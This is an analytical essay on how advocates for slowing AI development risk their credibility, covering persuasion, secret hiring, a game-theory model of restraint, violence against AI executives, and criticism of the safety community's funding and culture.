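Researchers are more likely to consider changing their work if they respect the person who asks and believe that person is being honest. Each of Wei Dai's proposals depends on this respect and trust but can also damage them. The damage can be limited to the advocate or extend to everyone who warns about AI.

### Persuasion and the credibility dilemma

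A commenter on Wei Dai's April 2012 post told the group that it looked like a modern doomsday cult to a typical person. Another complaint was that, if the danger were real, it would be very surprising if the best guide to it were the group's leading thinker, a popular blogger with no other notable achievements and an unusually extreme view. This reasoning is a sensible way for a busy outsider to decide whom to read, but it is weak evidence about whether the argument is correct.

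The group could have answered by publishing AI research that the field respected, but Wei Dai objected that this would speed up the progress he wanted to slow. An ordinary paper would speed it up only slightly. Suppose three people spend a year on one, adding three person-years to capabilities research, and their new standing helps them persuade one average researcher to leave the field. If employers replace half of the lost work, the departure removes half a person-year each year and offsets the paper after six years. Three departures would offset it after two. But the papers that win the most respect are often the ones other researchers build on. A group that had produced AlexNet, for example, would have had the whole field's attention, but would also have done more than almost anyone to accelerate the field.

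One of Holden Karnofsky's suggestions in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) offered a way round the dilemma. The institute could develop harmless innovations that outsiders would recognise as achievements, preferably ones that would sell. A successful product unrelated to AI would have earned credibility without bringing superintelligence closer. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and was explaining why it would not recommend the institute. Given how much the institute claimed was at stake, he expected more impressive endorsements, and he had seen no public statement from its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, that showed agreement with its specific views. He also saw no good evidence for many supporters' belief that its staff were unusually rational.

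Karnofsky had other complaints, including a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the institute's budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser read a draft and accepted that the criticisms were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. The loss of standing with this funder did not last, and Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, was by far MIRI's largest donor in 2020.

Careless arguments may do more lasting harm. A critic in the comments on *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* thought the institute could do the most damage through outreach to leading researchers, by tying concern about safety to "crankery". The critic's example was Yudkowsky's defense of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Yudkowsky argued partly that many-worlds is simpler than its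 rivals, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate a theory's predictions.

The critic replied that such a program must predict what one particular observer sees, so it needs extra instructions to find that observer among the branches. Without this requirement, the simplest explanation of the universe would be a short program that runs through every possible physical theory, which explains nothing. The critic, who did not claim that many-worlds is false, worried that technical concepts impress people who understand them less well than the speaker and put off people who understand them better. An AI researcher could believe in the danger and still conclude that the institute's staff were cranks.

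One participant thought the question was too subtle to justify condemning a whole organisation. Another said that many forum readers already knew the objection. Neither reply does much to address the risk that a busy expert will stop reading at the first bad argument. The expert may then ignore better versions of it, as Steven Byrnes later warned about insulting outreach, and this harms other safety researchers who did not make the mistake.

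Later events have supported Wei Dai's own solution, which was to recruit respected allies. Hinton and Bengio had already earned their authority through decades of capabilities research when they began to warn people about that work, so they didn't have to spend more time earning it.

### Asking others to stop while building AI

The reader who accused the institute of hypocrisy in April 2012 expected its appeals to other researchers to have almost no effect, and suggested that a cosmetic split between an activist wing and a development team might help. The split would have made matters worse if anyone had discovered that the two groups were still working together.

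Karnofsky's essay strengthened the charge of hypocrisy. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an AI the institute had designed to be Friendly above 90%, even if 100 brilliant, experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. A small error in the AI's goals or its picture of the world would be enough to cause disaster, and nobody could have tested the theory first. He thought it safer to build what he called tool AI, which works out possible answers and lets people decide whether to act on them. A researcher who agreed with him had good reason to ask the institute to stop its own work.

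The institute could escape the charge by abandoning its plan to build a superintelligence, but AI companies that warn about AI cannot escape it so easily. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) called their warnings self-flattery that might also attract investment, and noted that Altman had warned energy companies about AI attacks on the electricity grid while trying to sell them OpenAI's products. A company can profit from a true warning, but outsiders learn less from it if the company would have had a reason to give it even if it were false.

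Suppose a listener thinks the danger has a 10% chance of being serious. If companies would issue warnings 80% of the time when it is serious and 60% of the time when it is not, hearing a warning should raise the listener's estimate to only about 13%. If an employee would resign in protest 5% of the time when the danger is serious and 1% of the time when it is not, a resignation should raise it to about 36%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an act that requires personal sacrifice can persuade people who are not persuaded by a statement alone.

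People who gain this credibility by leaving may lose money and face personal attacks. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and critics then used his short time there against him. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile opinion article, called it a "remarkably short stint". If he had stayed for years, critics could have asked why he helped to build something he thought so dangerous. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes long social media threads claiming to expose former employees who warn about AI, and tabloid articles that he suspects someone planted. Johnston sympathises with the people under attack, and his suspicion about the tabloids is not proof.

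How much a person loses by resigning also depends on the job they leave. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in the same period and joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Organisations like METR can use a safety researcher's skills and may admire the decision to resign. A capabilities researcher who wants to stop that work has fewer such employers.

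### Secret hiring and trust between researchers

Secret hiring of the kind Wei Dai proposed would damage reputations mainly if the secret got out. A programme with a 5% chance of exposure each year has about a 40% chance of exposure within ten years. Its researchers would then have to explain why they had stopped publishing. People would also trust other safety organisations less, because those organisations could not easily prove that they had no secret programme.

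Wei Dai's unexplained "contingency plans" would look especially bad after a leak, because people on the same forum were discussing sabotage a few months later.

Researchers can react strongly even to a much smaller secret. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, commissioned from dozens of mathematicians. Many of them did not know that OpenAI had paid for the project and would have access to most of the problems. When this became public, some said they were not sure they would have contributed had they known. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It continued to work with mathematicians, so a prompt admission may limit the damage, though an organisation whose whole purpose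 was secret would find it harder to make one.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a more open way of withholding results. A journal could check a discovery, announce that it exists without giving details, record who made it first, and help fund the researchers. Szilard and his colleagues used part of this method when physicists sent papers to journals to establish priority but asked the journals to delay publication. Researchers would keep the credit for their work, and nobody would have to lie about whether secret research existed. But rivals would also learn from the announcements where to look.

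### Why even talk of hindering research seemed harmful

A participant in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* asked how close AGI would have to be before the forum should turn to the methods of eco-terrorists. Someone replied that it would be a catastrophe for the community if anyone even loosely connected with it did anything to hinder research. At best, this person said, more people would call its members cranks, and at worst the FBI would get involved. Another reader said such comments made it seem more likely, though still improbable, that the forum housed a dangerous cult with hidden weapons. This reader had hesitated to join because of this undertone and expected to leave if it became more common.

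One participant argued that researchers would stop if they knew their project was about to destroy the world. Outsiders would know no more than the researchers, because a dangerous project would look like one of the thousands of ambitious AI projects that fail. People would therefore almost never have the certainty that might seem to justify drastic action, while talking about it would immediately lose the group support. Sabotage would also lead researchers to work in secret, where nobody could monitor them.

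Another participant predicted that the public would side with the victims and see everyone who warned about AI as a terrorist. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation, when a reaction to one thing spreads to similar things. People might then ignore the danger because they associated it with violence.

Someone replied sarcastically that it was apparently better to let an AI destroy everything than to have people look down on the community. This criticism would be fair if members valued their reputation for its own sake, but they needed it to recruit researchers and influence companies, so losing it would have made a catastrophe more likely. The moral case against violence does not depend on its effect on reputation, and one participant simply voted against endorsing crime of any kind.

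### Violence and the campaign groups

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document describing a plan to kill Altman and warning of humanity's "impending extinction" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures and was experiencing a mental health crisis (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

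His known links to campaigners are slight. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. A smaller group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

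Stop AI had a much closer connection to an earlier incident. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that in November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said she had expelled Kirchner and his co-founder from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

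These groups had rules against violence and enforced them, but still faced questions about an attack by someone who had never been a member. The 2012 participant had predicted something close to this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote two days after the attack that "the doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. Others responded that AI executives had also warned of disaster.

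Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring people's concerns could make violence more likely. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) also blamed enthusiasts, saying that describing AI as disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate.

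Campaigners cannot reduce this risk to zero. If a warning reached 50 million people and one in 10 million responded with violence, there would be five attacks, and we could infer almost nothing from them about the other listeners. Agustín Covarrubias, whose non-profit encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it right to blame the safety community, but said that preventing radicalisation required continuing effort. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful protest gives angry people something else to do.

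Hostility to AI also has causes other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers". Police did not give a motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Princeton group that counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Many residents near data centres worry about electricity bills and noise.

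### Criticism of the safety community's culture and funding

Scholars have criticised the people who warn about AI as well as their warnings. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a network connected by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Many of its members share a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If people in the same network advise a student on a career, pay for the student's research and judge the results, agreement within the network is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

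Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in a paper published the same month. They argued that people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it share a set of utopian ideas with roots in eugenics, and that both groups distract from the harm AI already does. They recommended building systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose instead of AGI. Campaigners for a slowdown could agree with much of that, so they have lost potential allies through the distrust between the two sides.

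Funding brought AI safety a more damaging association, with Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism whose foundation had funded AI safety work, and he went to prison for stealing billions of dollars from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2026, almost four years after the exchange collapsed, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, was still using the case against effective altruists. The Free Press Journal reports that he accused them of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. The fraud has given opponents an easy comparison for years, though it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

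Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He argues that the industry insiders and political groups who promote attacks on those warnings deserve the same scepticism.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

By 2022, many safety advocates were reluctant to discuss slowing AI because they did not want to alienate friends who worked on it. Grace thought the advocates had dismissed the idea too quickly. She found it odd that people who had spent some 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence thought coordinating a slowdown was too ambitious.

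She argued that caution is cooperative, since AI researchers do not want to destroy the world and many already take the risk seriously. She accepted that some researchers might punish advocates for asking them to slow down, but she objected to calling such a request a betrayal, because nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else. She also thought the word itself was harmful, just as describing every evening with friends as cheating on a partner might reasonably lead the partner to start feeling hurt.

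Grace pointed out that people outside the safety community could do some of the campaigning, so that people who depended on friendships with researchers would not have to. She also listed measures that few people would find hostile, such as agreeing in advance on what would make a laboratory pause, or moving money from building larger models to understanding existing ones. Societies often restrain valuable technologies, which can do great harm when the technology would have saved lives. US regulators, for example, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

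Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. In her model, two players choose whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. If building destroys the world, each player loses 10 units, plus the 1 unit for building if they built. The table shows one player's expected result.

| Who builds | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
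|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the other player | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, if there is no chance of destruction, and by refraining if destruction is certain. At a 50% chance, each does better by doing what the other does, so both can keep to an agreement not to build as long as they trust each other. A player who builds alone expects 9 − 20*p* units, where *p* is the chance of destruction. Each gets zero if neither builds, so building alone is worse than that when *p* is above 45%.

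Most AI researchers think the risk is well below 45%. However, in the model, the end of the world is no worse than losing an arms race, and Grace said the numbers were made up. If each player lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, a lone builder would expect 9 − 110*p*, and mutual restraint could hold once *p* was above about 8%. An advocate who proposes a joint slowdown under those conditions is offering both players something better than a race.

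One objection in later forum discussions was that a slowdown might mainly penalise careful companies. Restrictions might cover those that openly say they are building AGI and employ safety teams, but miss competitors that describe their products as ordinary tools. Advocates would then hurt the companies most willing to listen to them. Grace guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be worthwhile but said she could go either way. Her evidence that people are easy to convince came largely from her own conversations, including some with taxi drivers.

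### Company leaders and their opponents

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to pace their development. He wrote that competitive pressure could not justify letting capabilities get ahead of the ability to align and monitor AI. The Free Press Journal reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported independent oversight and slower development. Some of the industry's most powerful people were now calling for a slowdown, after years in which advocates had feared that doing so would turn the industry against them. However, a company gives up much less by stating support than by delaying its work.

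Their support brought a different accusation. The Dossier described Amodei's plan for outside monitors, government intervention and eventual international coordination as an attempt to create a cartel. It argued that companies that had raced ahead without such rules now wanted to impose them on smaller competitors. The Dossier offers little evidence about Amodei's motives, but the concern about competition is reasonable. A $10 million compliance cost is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but some of them might later build dangerous systems.

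Opponents of regulation were already well organised. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who favour regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Yet OpenAI's chief executive was asking for federal safety rules. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, became a leading opponent of a slowdown. President Trump told a technology conference, on a call through Huang's phone, that the warnings were a hoax.

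### Do the fears of 2012 still hold?

The fear of looking like cranks is much weaker now, at least among AI researchers. In AI Impacts' surveys, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The question was about safety research, so the answers don't show how respondents felt about people who ask them to stop their own work. The subject has also gained respect beyond the field. After the incidents of summer 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in the left-wing magazine The Nation, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

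The fear that violence would discredit everyone who warns about AI looks more justified than it did in 2012, but the damage has been less complete than participants expected. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, he and other industry leaders were openly supporting oversight or a slower pace. Critics are more likely to accuse advocates of having too much money and influence than to dismiss them as an obscure cult. Publishing respected AI research would not answer that accusation, so openness about funding and motives has become more important, while the old credibility dilemma matters less than it did.

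| Approach | Main cost | Who bears it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading researchers | Experts who hear a careless argument may ignore better ones for years | The advocate, and others who warn about AI | Simple arguments that experts have checked; support from respected researchers who already agree |
| Career change | A charge of hypocrisy that lasts as long as the advocate builds AI; lost income and public attacks for those who leave | Organisations that build AI while warning about it; departing researchers | Advocates who do not build AI themselves; jobs for people who leave |
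| Secret hiring | Lost trust after exposure, which is hard to repair because nobody can easily prove that no secrets remain | The recruits, their employer and other safety groups | Honest terms for recruits; disclosure of sponsors; a record of discoveries for later credit |
| Appeals to funders and governments | Suspicion that companies want a cartel or that donors control the message | Companies that support regulation; groups that depend on a few donors | Public funding records; a wider range of donors; lighter rules for small developers |
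| Publicity | Association with violence, which returns with each new incident; organised political opposition | The victims of any attack; peaceful campaigners | Clear bans on violence; careful vetting and prompt expulsions; peaceful ways to take part |
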